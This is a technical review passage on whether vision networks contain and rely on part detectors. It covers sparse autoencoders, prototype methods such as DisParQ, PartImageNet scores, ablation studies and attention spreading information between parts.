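The encoder W_enc gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction for each entry. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry's score, plus a learned offset b. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over the tokens of the training photographs.

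Suppose tokens have only two numbers, b is zero, and the dictionary has entries for fur (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and muzzles (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each entry by multiplying its direction by the token, number by number, and adding the products. A token of (1.2, 1.6) over a dog's muzzle then gets scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the muzzle entry, and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the token exactly. Without a muzzle entry, it would keep the grass entry and leave an error of 1.2² = 1.44, so learning a muzzle entry would reduce the training error if muzzles are common. With k = 2, the fur and grass entries together reproduce the token exactly, so a muzzle entry would no longer reduce the error.

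The error does not measure whether entries match parts, so the muzzle may get its own entry, share one with the rest of the head, or be split across several, depending partly on which k and dictionary size the researcher chose.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained TopK dictionaries on the layers of three vision transformers: a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, DINOv2 and CLIP. Entries that never reach the top k would learn nothing, so a second, smaller loss trained idle entries to predict what the active ones missed. The researchers chose dictionaries whose squared error was less than 15 per cent of the activations' squared length. Deeper layers generally needed more entries or a larger k to reach this level, except for the last two layers.

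### What people saw in the entries

Kim and colleagues compared dictionary entries with raw channels in a blind test. For each layer, they drew 640 examples at random from the two kinds of unit and showed raters what produced the strongest responses. The raters judged whether each unit was interpretable, scoring yes as 1, maybe as 0.5 and no as 0. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 students with no special knowledge of the field. Both groups rated the entries higher than the channels in every layer.

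This is good evidence that the entries are easier to interpret, but the raters saw only the strongest responses, as did those who judged Network Dissection's labels. Raters would also say yes to an entry with a clear pattern that isn't a part.

The team then described 200 entries per layer, about 6,600 in all. Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and objects and their parts became more common in deeper ones. Kim and colleagues classed a dog, a dog's nose and the sky all as "object". They therefore did not count part detectors separately, and their results cannot be compared with the 6 or 7 per cent found among AlexNet's filters.

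One entry in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. An entry in the sixth layer responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal, although the foreheads look quite different. Only a masking test could show whether the pixels of the forehead are enough to activate it.

The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their entries responded to the narrow space between two objects or to the vanishing point of a scene.

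### How the entries combine

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the token vectors it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Kim and colleagues used their dictionaries to trace how an entry in one layer affects entries in the next. For an earlier entry of strength u and a later one of strength d, they estimated the importance of the link as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

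Here m is the score for the class minus the average score for all classes, and u′ is the earlier entry's median strength over the dataset. The product approximates how much m would fall if u dropped to u′ and only d passed on the change. The method starts from the entries that matter most in the last layer and works backwards, keeping the most important entries in each layer to form a circuit C.

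To measure how much of the class score such a circuit explains, they used its faithfulness,

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

where G is the full set of entries and ∅ is the empty circuit. A faithfulness of 100 per cent means that the circuit alone reproduces the network's score. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Units in the circuit | ViT, % | DINOv2, % | CLIP, % |
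|---|---|---|---|
| Random channels | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Selected channels | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random dictionary entries | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected dictionary entries | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The selected entries do far better than the selected channels, especially in CLIP. Much of this success depends on correcting for noise in the transformers' gradients. Without that correction, the entries reach 74.2, 64.1 and 52.2 per cent. The links inside the circuits are less complete than the class scores suggest. Switching off a circuit's entries in one layer reduced its entries in later layers by about 54 per cent on average, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits.

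Some circuits resemble those in InceptionV1. In the ordinary ViT, entries for colour contrast feed a line detector, which feeds a curve detector. The curve detector feeds a detector of larger curves, two layers after the line detector. The ViT also has entries that respond to particular positions in the image, regardless of what is there, and several of these feed an entry for the left side of objects. This second circuit includes an error term for the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reproduce.

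These diagrams show less about nearby features than the weights of a convolutional network do. Kim and colleagues averaged each entry over all the tokens before measuring its links, so a link from "line" to "curve" doesn't show whether the line was next to the curve or in the far corner.

For one photograph of a freight car, the final "freight car" entry drew on entries for a container, wheels and graffiti. The first two describe the vehicle, but graffiti just appears on many freight cars in ImageNet. Kim and colleagues found such misleading entries in seven classes, using a single photograph for each, and switched them off. The network then got better at telling photographs of the real object from photographs with only the misleading feature, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.854 to 0.904. Its accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. A faithful circuit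 can therefore mix parts with surroundings, because the network itself uses both.

### Prototype models

A prototype is a learned reference vector. The model treats it as a point and measures how close the vector for each image region is to it. A dictionary entry, by contrast, can be present at any strength and alongside other entries.

ProtoPNet (2019) learns separate prototypes for each class, so a beagle's muzzle and a terrier's would have different prototypes. It classifies an image by how closely the image's patches match the prototypes. PIP-Net (2023) shares prototypes between classes. It first learns them without class labels, then trains a classifier on top of them. PDiscoFormer (2024) divides an image into a small, fixed set of parts plus the background. It uses only class labels, with extra loss terms that favor coherent and distinct regions.

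ProtoPNet computes its class scores from its prototypes, so the model certainly uses them. A sparse autoencoder describes an existing network, which makes its decisions without the autoencoder's dictionary. But prototypes built into a classifier describe only that classifier, and an ordinary one may work differently.

### DisParQ

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and learns 1,024 prototypes from its patch tokens, without class labels, part masks or text. It first merges the tokens of the last four layers and enlarges the 16 × 16 grid to 32 × 32, using the original image as a guide. It then measures the distance from each position to every prototype and selects the 16 prototypes that best match the photograph overall. Finally, it assigns each position to the nearest of those 16, so a position over the dog's muzzle belongs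 to exactly one concept.

A single prototype would lose the differences between muzzles, so for each concept in a photograph, DisParQ averages the vectors of its region and subtracts the prototype. It stores the difference as an "attribute" of 16 codes with 64 possible values each, or 96 bits. A decoder then predicts DINOv2's summary of the whole image from the concepts, their positions and their attributes.

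A simple classifier trained on the prediction gets 83.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs right, almost as many as one trained on DINOv2's own summary (83.4 per cent). But much of the information is in how each part looks, so a list of parts alone isn't enough to classify ImageNet. In a separate test, removing the attributes lowered classification accuracy by 12.2 points.

### Scores on PartImageNet

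Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ with other methods on PartImageNet, which has masks for 40 kinds of part. The four scores in the table below measure different things.

For mean IoU, they matched each annotated part in a photograph with a different concept, choosing the best overall pairing, and averaged the IoUs. They redid the pairing for every photograph, so if concept 12 exactly covers the muzzle in one and concept 40 exactly covers it in the next, both matches get a perfect score.

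Consistency requires the concept to stay the same across photographs. It averages the IoU between each concept and part over all photographs that contain either one, then takes the highest average for each part. Concepts 12 and 40 would each have an IoU of 1 in one photograph and 0 in the other, so the consistency would be 0.5. Of the four scores, consistency comes closest to measuring whether a unit detects a part.

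Purity measures how much of the annotated area is named correctly when each concept is given the name of the part it covers most often. Retrieval tests whether the concepts inside a marked part, such as a wing, can be used to find the same part elsewhere. It succeeds if the region with the most similar concepts in any other photograph is also a wing.

PatchSAE and MSAE in the table are other types of sparse autoencoder, and ProtoQuant is another prototype method. All the methods use DINOv2, and only PDiscoFormer learned from class labels.

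| Method | Concepts available | Mean IoU, % | Consistency, % | Purity, % | Retrieval, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 2,048 | 24.8 | 9.8 | 68.8 | 58.3 |
| PatchSAE | 49,152 | 25.0 | 4.4 | 76.2 | 48.6 |
| MSAE | 8,192 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 59.0 | 41.2 |
| PIP-Net, first stage | 768 | 29.0 | 10.2 | 68.5 | 66.6 |
| ProtoQuant, first stage | 2,048 | 33.7 | 7.3 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| DisParQ | 1,024 | 35.9 | 16.3 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
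| PDiscoFormer | 50 | 29.1 | 2.0 | 54.9 | 71.8 |

DisParQ has the best mean IoU and by far the best consistency. ProtoQuant nearly equals it in retrieval and slightly exceeds it in purity, but its concepts are much less consistent. Splitting parts into smaller pieces easily raises purity, because a tiny piece rarely crosses a boundary. When Pardyl and colleagues increased the number of DisParQ prototypes from 1,024 to 8,192, purity rose by 4 points and consistency fell from 16.3 to about 5.8.

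The ranking also depends on the task. In bird photographs, PDiscoFormer located marked points such as the beak with an average error of 2.9 per cent of the image's width, compared with 9.4 per cent for DisParQ. A small set of parts seems to work well when every image shows the same kind of object.

### Where DisParQ's lead comes from

Pardyl and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. They used the evaluation scores to pick the best version of each sparse autoencoder, which favours the autoencoders. But DisParQ's standard settings had the highest consistency of 20 combinations tried on these photographs, which favours DisParQ.

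The limit of 16 concepts per photograph suits DisParQ, which was designed around it. PatchSAE and MSAE were trained without such a limit and had to drop all but their 16 strongest entries. A TopK autoencoder with 1,024 entries and a limit of 64 reached a consistency of 13.6 per cent, which removes more than half of DisParQ's lead. Its mean IoU was 25.7, still about 10 points below DisParQ's.

DisParQ's finer grid explains little of the difference. In the first stage of training, keeping DINOv2's original 16 × 16 grid lowered mean IoU by only 0.4 points.

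A smoothing term in the training matters much more. It penalises neighbouring positions that belong to different concepts, and the penalty is larger when their vectors are similar. In tests with a simpler way of enlarging the grid, removing this term cut mean IoU from 33.2 to 26.3 per cent and consistency from 15.1 to 7.2 per cent. The reduced scores are close to the TopK autoencoder's, and the consistency is lower than the autoencoder's. Most of DisParQ's lead therefore seems to come from a built-in assumption that a concept should fill a connected region. The assumption is reasonable for parts, but it comes from the researchers, so DisParQ's neat outlines are weaker evidence about how DINOv2 itself divides an image.

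DisParQ's concepts aren't necessarily local in the stronger sense either. Pardyl and colleagues point out that DINOv2's tokens can carry information from outside the region a concept appears to cover.

They also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. The 120 participants looked at examples of a concept from birds, cars or PartImageNet, then chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were right 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for PIP-Net and 53 per cent for CFM, a dictionary built on a network trained with text. Guessing would give 25 per cent. If participants either recognised the concept or guessed at random, they recognised it in (69 − 25) / 75, or 59 per cent, of DisParQ's cases and 47 per cent of PIP-Net's. The study did not include a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2, so its results can't show whether people prefer DisParQ to one.

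### Concepts outside the object

A much larger dictionary shows that useful concepts needn't be parts. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on DINOv2, using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and allowing eight entries per token. Sparse autoencoders can learn a different dictionary each time they are trained, so the team made the results more repeatable by restricting every entry to a weighted average of real activations. The dictionary accounts for over 88 per cent of the variance in the tokens.

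They then asked which entries matter for different tasks. For a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, an entry's importance is its average strength multiplied by how closely its direction matches the classifier's weights for the class. Outlining objects relied mainly on entries that respond at boundaries, while judging depth relied on three kinds of visual cues to distance.

Classification used a wider range of entries, including some that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, which respond everywhere in the image except on the object. An "Elsewhere" concept for rabbits would have an IoU of almost zero with any part of a rabbit, so selecting entries by their overlap with part masks would exclude it. If it responds only when a rabbit is present, the background tokens must contain information about the rabbit.

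### Does a part need more than one direction?

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that each concept is a single direction. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which Fel and colleagues take as their starting point. Under that hypothesis, a layer also has many more concept directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at once.

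This can fail for a part, as in the earlier example of muzzles seen from the front and in profile. The views may also vary smoothly. Suppose a network represents muzzles in a plane, where the angle represents which way the muzzle points and the distance from the origin represents how clearly it is visible. No single direction gives a high value for every muzzle. A sparse autoencoder would probably cover the plane with several entries, each for a range of angles. If each of eight entries detected all of a different eighth of the muzzles and no others, together they would detect every muzzle, but the best one would have a consistency of only 12.5 per cent.

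That is within the range of the scores in the table, so low consistency may partly reflect splitting. The curve detectors that Kim and colleagues found in the ordinary ViT are split this way, since each responds to one angle and together they cover all angles. One remedy is a dictionary that keeps or drops small groups of directions together. The length of the combined vector would then indicate whether there is a muzzle, and its angle would indicate the view. DisParQ instead uses one prototype for the part and a separate attribute for its appearance.

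Fel and colleagues found several signs that DINOv2 doesn't fit the linear hypothesis neatly. The dictionary's directions became more alike during training than the hypothesis predicts, and some pairs of entries pointed in opposite directions. The tokens of a single photograph formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed position information.

They propose that a token is a sum of mixtures,

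x = Σ_h Σ_i λ(h, i) · a(h, i)

where the weights λ are never negative and add up to 1 within each group h. The vectors a(h, i) are archetypes. A token over a rabbit might be near "rabbit" in a group of animals, "brown" in a group of colours and "fluffy" in a group of textures. Attention could produce this arrangement naturally, since each head computes a weighted average and the layer adds up the results from its heads.

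On this view, a concept is a bounded region around an archetype. Moving far enough along a "muzzle" direction would leave the region, so a stronger response would not always mean a better example of a muzzle. Fel and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and other arrangements might also fit the observations.

### Must a network divide images as people do?

Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, whether or not it uses the parts that people name. A mixture of fur and shadow that has no name may be as useful as a muzzle. People name the parts that they handle, talk about or see moving. A search for muzzles, ears and eyes may therefore miss most of what a network has learned, or give a familiar name to a unit that detects something with different boundaries. The vanishing points, "Elsewhere" concepts and corners that must fit a patch support this argument.

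Parts reflect patterns in images as well as habits of language. The pixels of a dog's muzzle appear together, move together when the head turns, and recur in every breed, so a compact description of many photographs can save space by having a code for the muzzle. Dictionaries learned without part labels should therefore find some parts.

The retrieval scores give a rough test of whether dictionaries separate parts from one another. Pardyl and colleagues calculated that a method using only which part labels tend to occur in the same photographs, which roughly indicates the kind of object, would retrieve the right part 43.9 per cent of the time. DisParQ scores far higher, at 79.7 per cent, and so does the TopK autoencoder, at 58.3 per cent, without using the smoothing term. PatchSAE scores only slightly above 43.9 per cent and MSAE slightly below. Some dictionaries therefore do separate parts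 without being trained to, but how well they do so depends heavily on the method.

Part of the mismatch also comes from the human labels. For a four-legged animal, PartImageNet marks the head, body, feet and tail, but not the muzzle, ears or eyes. In the earlier example, the muzzle covered 400 pixels and the head 1,200, so a concept that outlined the muzzle perfectly would have an IoU of only 0.33 with "head". To find out whether DINOv2 has a concept for muzzles, someone would have to compare its concepts with outlines of muzzles.

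## Does the network rely on its part detectors?

A unit can outline muzzles accurately and still have no effect on the label. For example, its activation map would match the muzzle masks even if every later layer gave the unit a weight of zero. To find out whether a network relies on a unit, one has to change something and measure the effect on the class score.

Researchers can do this in two ways. They can remove the muzzle from the image, which tests whether the network uses muzzles at all. Or they can leave the image unchanged and ablate the unit, which means fixing its response at zero or another neutral value while the rest of the network runs as usual. The table gives the most likely meaning of each combination of results.

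| | Ablating the unit lowers the "dog" score | Ablating the unit changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the muzzle lowers the score** | The network uses the muzzle, possibly through this unit | The network uses the muzzle, but through other units, or other units can replace this one |
| **Removing the muzzle changes nothing** | The unit matters, but probably for something other than the muzzle | There is no sign that the network needs either, perhaps because the eyes and ears are enough |

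Even the top left result doesn't prove that the unit carries the evidence from the muzzle, so it helps to remove the muzzle and the unit together. Suppose the "dog" score is 10, and falls to 7 without the muzzle and to 8 without the unit. If the unit responds only to the muzzle, its response is already zero when the muzzle is missing, so removing both should also give 7. A score of 5 would mean that the two effects add up, so the unit was responding to something else in the photograph.

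### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively are also the ones a network needs most. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest is its average response to all the others. A unit that responds to a single class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error increased.

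Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage ablating it would do. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. They concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

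Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they ablated a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

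More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points when removed, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions in the same layer. The largest drops were smaller for random directions than for single units in both AlexNet and a ResNet18.

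The two studies have consistent findings. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy more for the class most affected. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) again found that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network generalises, which is compatible with large effects on a few classes. The drop in accuracy for dogs is the relevant measure of whether a network uses muzzles to recognise them.

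Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a unit detects a part. A muzzle detector that responded equally to 100 dog breeds and never to the other 900 ImageNet classes would have a selectivity of 0.82, while a unit that responded only to the fur of one breed could have a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine selectivity for features.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which scene class would be harmed most by ablating a unit, based on the unit's overlap with each labelled concept in Network Dissection. On two AlexNets it was not trained on, the classifier was right for 38.7 per cent of the units, far better than guessing among 365 classes. The concepts a unit matches therefore help predict what the network uses it for.

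In one of their examples, ablating a wheel unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet did the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part. The images that most activate another unit in that network show trade signs on a white background. Ablating this unit hurts "ambulance" and "tow truck", which could suggest that it detects vehicle parts, but it also hurts "pop bottle".

### Ablating groups of units

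Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in the VGG-16 scene classifier, the same network in which they had counted the objects and parts that units detect. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone hurt performance on that class. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing groups on new images. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

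In the table, accuracy for "ski resort" comes from a balanced test in which the network separates ski resorts from all other scenes, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy over all classes requires choosing among 365 labels, so guessing gives 0.27 per cent.

| Units ablated | "Ski resort" accuracy, % | Accuracy over all classes, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0 | – |
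| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Results for the other classes were similar. Ablating the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while ablating the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched their labels better than units important to one class or none.

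This is strong evidence that the network depends on small groups of units. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on the concepts those units are labeled with, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them hurt performance, not by what they detected. Most of the units also detect whole objects rather than parts. The closest evidence for parts is the earlier finding that many of AlexNet's most important filters matched a part.

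### How redundancy hides reliance

Suppose two units respond to muzzles, each adds 2 points to the "dog" score, and "dog" leads "cat" by 3 points. Ablating either unit leaves "dog" ahead by 1, so the label stays the same. Ablating both puts "cat" ahead by 1. Someone who ablated one unit at a time and checked only the label would conclude that the network relies on neither.

Recording the score would reveal the loss in this case, but not always. If a later unit responds fully when either muzzle unit is active, the score doesn't change until both are off. Researchers therefore need to ablate groups of units and compare the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size. Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Accuracy for that class fell by 28 points on average after five removals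 and by more than 40 after ten. Removing units at random made almost no difference.

A network's redundancy depends on how it was trained. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, encourages a network to keep copies of the same information. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with half of the channels in its last convolutional layer switched off at each step. Compared with an AlexNet trained without this dropout, ablating any one of these channels did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer channels matched a labelled concept. Accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation also makes networks more robust to ablation and makes their units less selective.

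The problem is worse in wider networks. *Frivolous Units* (2019) distinguishes units that can be removed with little effect from units whose responses duplicate those of others, and shows that a network can have many of one kind without many of the other. As a network grows, both kinds tend to make up a larger share of its units. In a large network, finding that removing a single muzzle unit has no effect is therefore very weak evidence that the network doesn't rely on muzzle detectors.

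### How an unnatural value exaggerates reliance

Ablation replaces a unit's response with another value, which can itself disrupt later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". If a dog's muzzle is in plain view and the muzzle unit is set to zero, later layers lose the evidence for a muzzle. The zero may also act as evidence that the animal has no muzzle, or create a combination of responses that never occurred in training.

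To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the response with the constant that does the least damage,

a* = argmin_a E[ loss( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the network's normal output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and E is the average over inputs. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average of a mixture can't be lower than its lowest member.

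They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, using the task of completing sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant caused only 11.1 per cent of the damage caused by replacing it with zero, and 33.0 per cent of the damage caused by replacing it with its average value. So at least 88.9 per cent of that component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing.

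The proportions may be quite different in image classifiers. In a convolutional network, ReLU already sets many responses to zero, so zero is a common value. The average can be less typical. If a muzzle unit responds with 10 at one position in a hundred and with zero elsewhere, replacing its whole map with the average puts a faint response of 0.1 everywhere in the image. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that replacing responses with their average did more damage than setting them to zero. In a transformer, the entries of a token vector can be positive or negative, so zero has no such advantage. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), which ablates an object's tokens in models that answer questions about images, replaces them with the average of all the image's tokens at the same layer, on the grounds that this average is close to what the model normally processes.

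Removing a random direction as a control helps to show whether an effect comes from the particular direction removed or from disturbing the network at all. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), removing the direction that best predicted depth in a vision transformer increased the error in depth estimates by 49 to 165 per cent, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1 per cent. The same control would work for a muzzle direction. But the experiment measured how well a probe, a simple model fitted to the activations, could estimate depth. To test whether a classifier relies on its muzzle direction, researchers would have to measure the classifier's own score for "dog".

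### FunnyBirds

Removing a part from the image raises the same problem, because the altered image may be unlike anything in the training set. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoided this by drawing the birds with computer graphics and training networks on birds with missing parts.

Hesse and colleagues built every bird from the same neutral body by adding a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. There are 4 beaks, 6 sets of wings, 4 pairs of feet, 3 pairs of eyes and 9 tails, which gives 2,592 combinations. They chose 50 of these at random as species and made 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. In half of the training set, they removed between zero and five parts at random, so the networks were also trained on birds with missing parts, such as the beak. If the remaining parts fitted several species, all of those species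 counted as correct.

To measure a part's importance, they delete it and record how much the score for the species falls. They use these measurements to check explanation methods, most of which produce a heat map of the image regions that supposedly mattered. The correctness of a method is

correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2

where ρ is the average rank correlation between the importance a method assigns to each part and the measured importance. A score of 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. Completeness measures whether an explanation picks out the parts that the network needs and leaves out those it doesn't. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

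The table gives the best overall explanation method for three standard networks, followed by two networks that supply their own explanations.

| Network | Explanation method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
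| BagNet | Its own patch scores | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ProtoPNet | Its own prototypes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Most methods are better at finding the parts that matter than at ranking them. The method RISE on ViT-B/16 had the highest correctness, 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. ProtoPNet's score of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so the parts that its prototypes credited most tended to matter least.

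Hesse and colleagues looked at 1,000 of the image patches that ProtoPNet matched with its prototypes. Only 510 contained a part that was also in the prototype. About a quarter (26.3 per cent) contained no part of the bird, and 18.5 per cent contained four or five parts. A person who saw a beak in the prototype and assumed the network had matched it with another beak would often be wrong.

The controlled design also limits how far the results apply to ordinary classifiers. The species differ only in their parts, so a network has to use parts to tell them apart. The background objects are random and don't help identify the species, and removing them hardly affected the three standard networks. A network classifying photographs of dogs could also use fur, grass or collars. Deleting one part at a time measures each part's separate contribution but misses the effects of combinations. Hesse and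 colleagues tested explanations rather than internal units, so their scores don't show which units carried information from the beak.

### Removing parts from photographs

Covering a dog's muzzle with a grey or black patch raises the earlier problem with masks. The same problem affects LIME, an explanation method that masks different regions of an image and scores each one by its effect on the label. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the regions it ranked highest under different colours agreed little better than random choices would.

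Researchers blacked out the highest-ranked regions of images to see how quickly the label changed. For the ResNet-50, blacking out random regions changed the label about as quickly as blacking out the regions LIME had chosen for that network. For a small vision transformer, they removed tokens instead, and removing the regions chosen for that transformer changed the label fastest. So if a ResNet's score falls when someone covers the muzzle, that is weak evidence that the network relies on the muzzle, unless covering an equal area elsewhere has a much smaller effect.

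Inpainting replaces the muzzle with plausible surroundings, which avoids leaving an obvious patch. But the inpainting program may paint another muzzle on the dog, in which case the score stays high even if the network relies on muzzles. It may also leave a smooth area of fur that looks like some other animal, and the score may fall because of that new pattern.

A model can also use context to infer that an object or part is present. To keep this from spoiling its test, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes one object from each photograph by inpainting and checks whether the model still detects it. In a similar check for parts, *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), ten models that answer questions about images tended to report that a removed part was still there. The models in both papers also process language, so the results don't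 carry over directly to classifiers, but a muzzle unit could also respond to context when the muzzle is missing.

### Evidence from elsewhere in vision transformers

Self-attention makes this kind of error likely. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much information each part's tokens carry about the rest of the object. They averaged the tokens over one part, such as a bird's wing, and trained a simple classifier to predict attributes of every part from that average, such as the colour of the wing or the shape of the beak. Part specificity is the average precision when predicting a part's attributes from its own tokens, minus the average precision when predicting them from the tokens of other parts.

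If each token described only its own part, this difference would be large unless the parts' attributes were strongly correlated. A bird's head and wings often have related colours, so Aniraj and colleagues ran a control in which they blocked attention between parts in every layer. The table gives part specificity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Birds, normal attention | Birds, parts kept separate | Faces, normal attention | Faces, parts kept separate |
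|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With normal attention, the wrong part provided almost as much information as the right one. The effect is clearest for faces, whose attributes are less closely related to one another. So a unit that responds over the muzzle may be detecting the ears, though this doesn't show that a classifier uses the information that has spread.

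Aniraj and colleagues found a similar problem in chest X-rays, where a model might predict a disease from a drain tube instead of the affected tissue. With RAD DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the region that best predicted a finding overlapped the area marked by radiologists in only 53 per cent of cases, counting even the slightest overlap. Keeping the regions separate raised the share to 62 per cent.

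Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested classifiers that score each part and use those scores to choose the label. They processed each part's tokens without the rest of the image and, in a separate test, replaced a part's pixels with the average colour and measured how much of the part's score remained. They also compared the importance the classifier assigned to each part with the effect of removing it. The table gives the results for bird species. IsoPartFormer is their own classifier, which always processes parts separately but also has terms for pairs of parts.

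| Classifier | Normal accuracy, % | Accuracy with parts isolated, % | After retraining in isolation, % | Part score left after removal, % | Assigned and actual importance, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 83.7 | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 66.0 | 0.34 |
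| IsoPartFormer | – | – | 91.9 | 5.9 | 0.94 |

The drops in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because a network trained on whole images has not learned to process isolated parts. PDiscoFormer recovers most of its accuracy after retraining, so much of its drop probably came from the unfamiliar input. The scores that remain after a part is removed are more direct evidence. Most of the "beak" score remains without the beak, which suggests that it depends largely on something else, though the percentage that remains could also be high because the score is never close to zero.

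Another comparison suggests that attention is the likely cause. Tomczyk and colleagues took a frozen DINOv2 with a fixed set of parts and changed only whether the parts could exchange information. Blocking the exchange raised the correlation between assigned and actual importance from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. A transformer can therefore classify birds well from separate parts, but its ordinary part scores aren't evidence that it classifies them this way.

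Of these findings, the spread of information between parts is the best replicated on newer networks, because the two 2026 studies found it with different tests and several kinds of transformer. The unit ablations were done on older convolutional networks, and the experiments on transformers mostly remove something larger than a part or something different. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), for instance, disables between 5 and 50 per cent of whole layers in object detectors. The circuits that Kim and colleagues traced show that transformer classifiers depend on particular dictionary entries, but they don't show that the classifiers depend on part detectors specifically.
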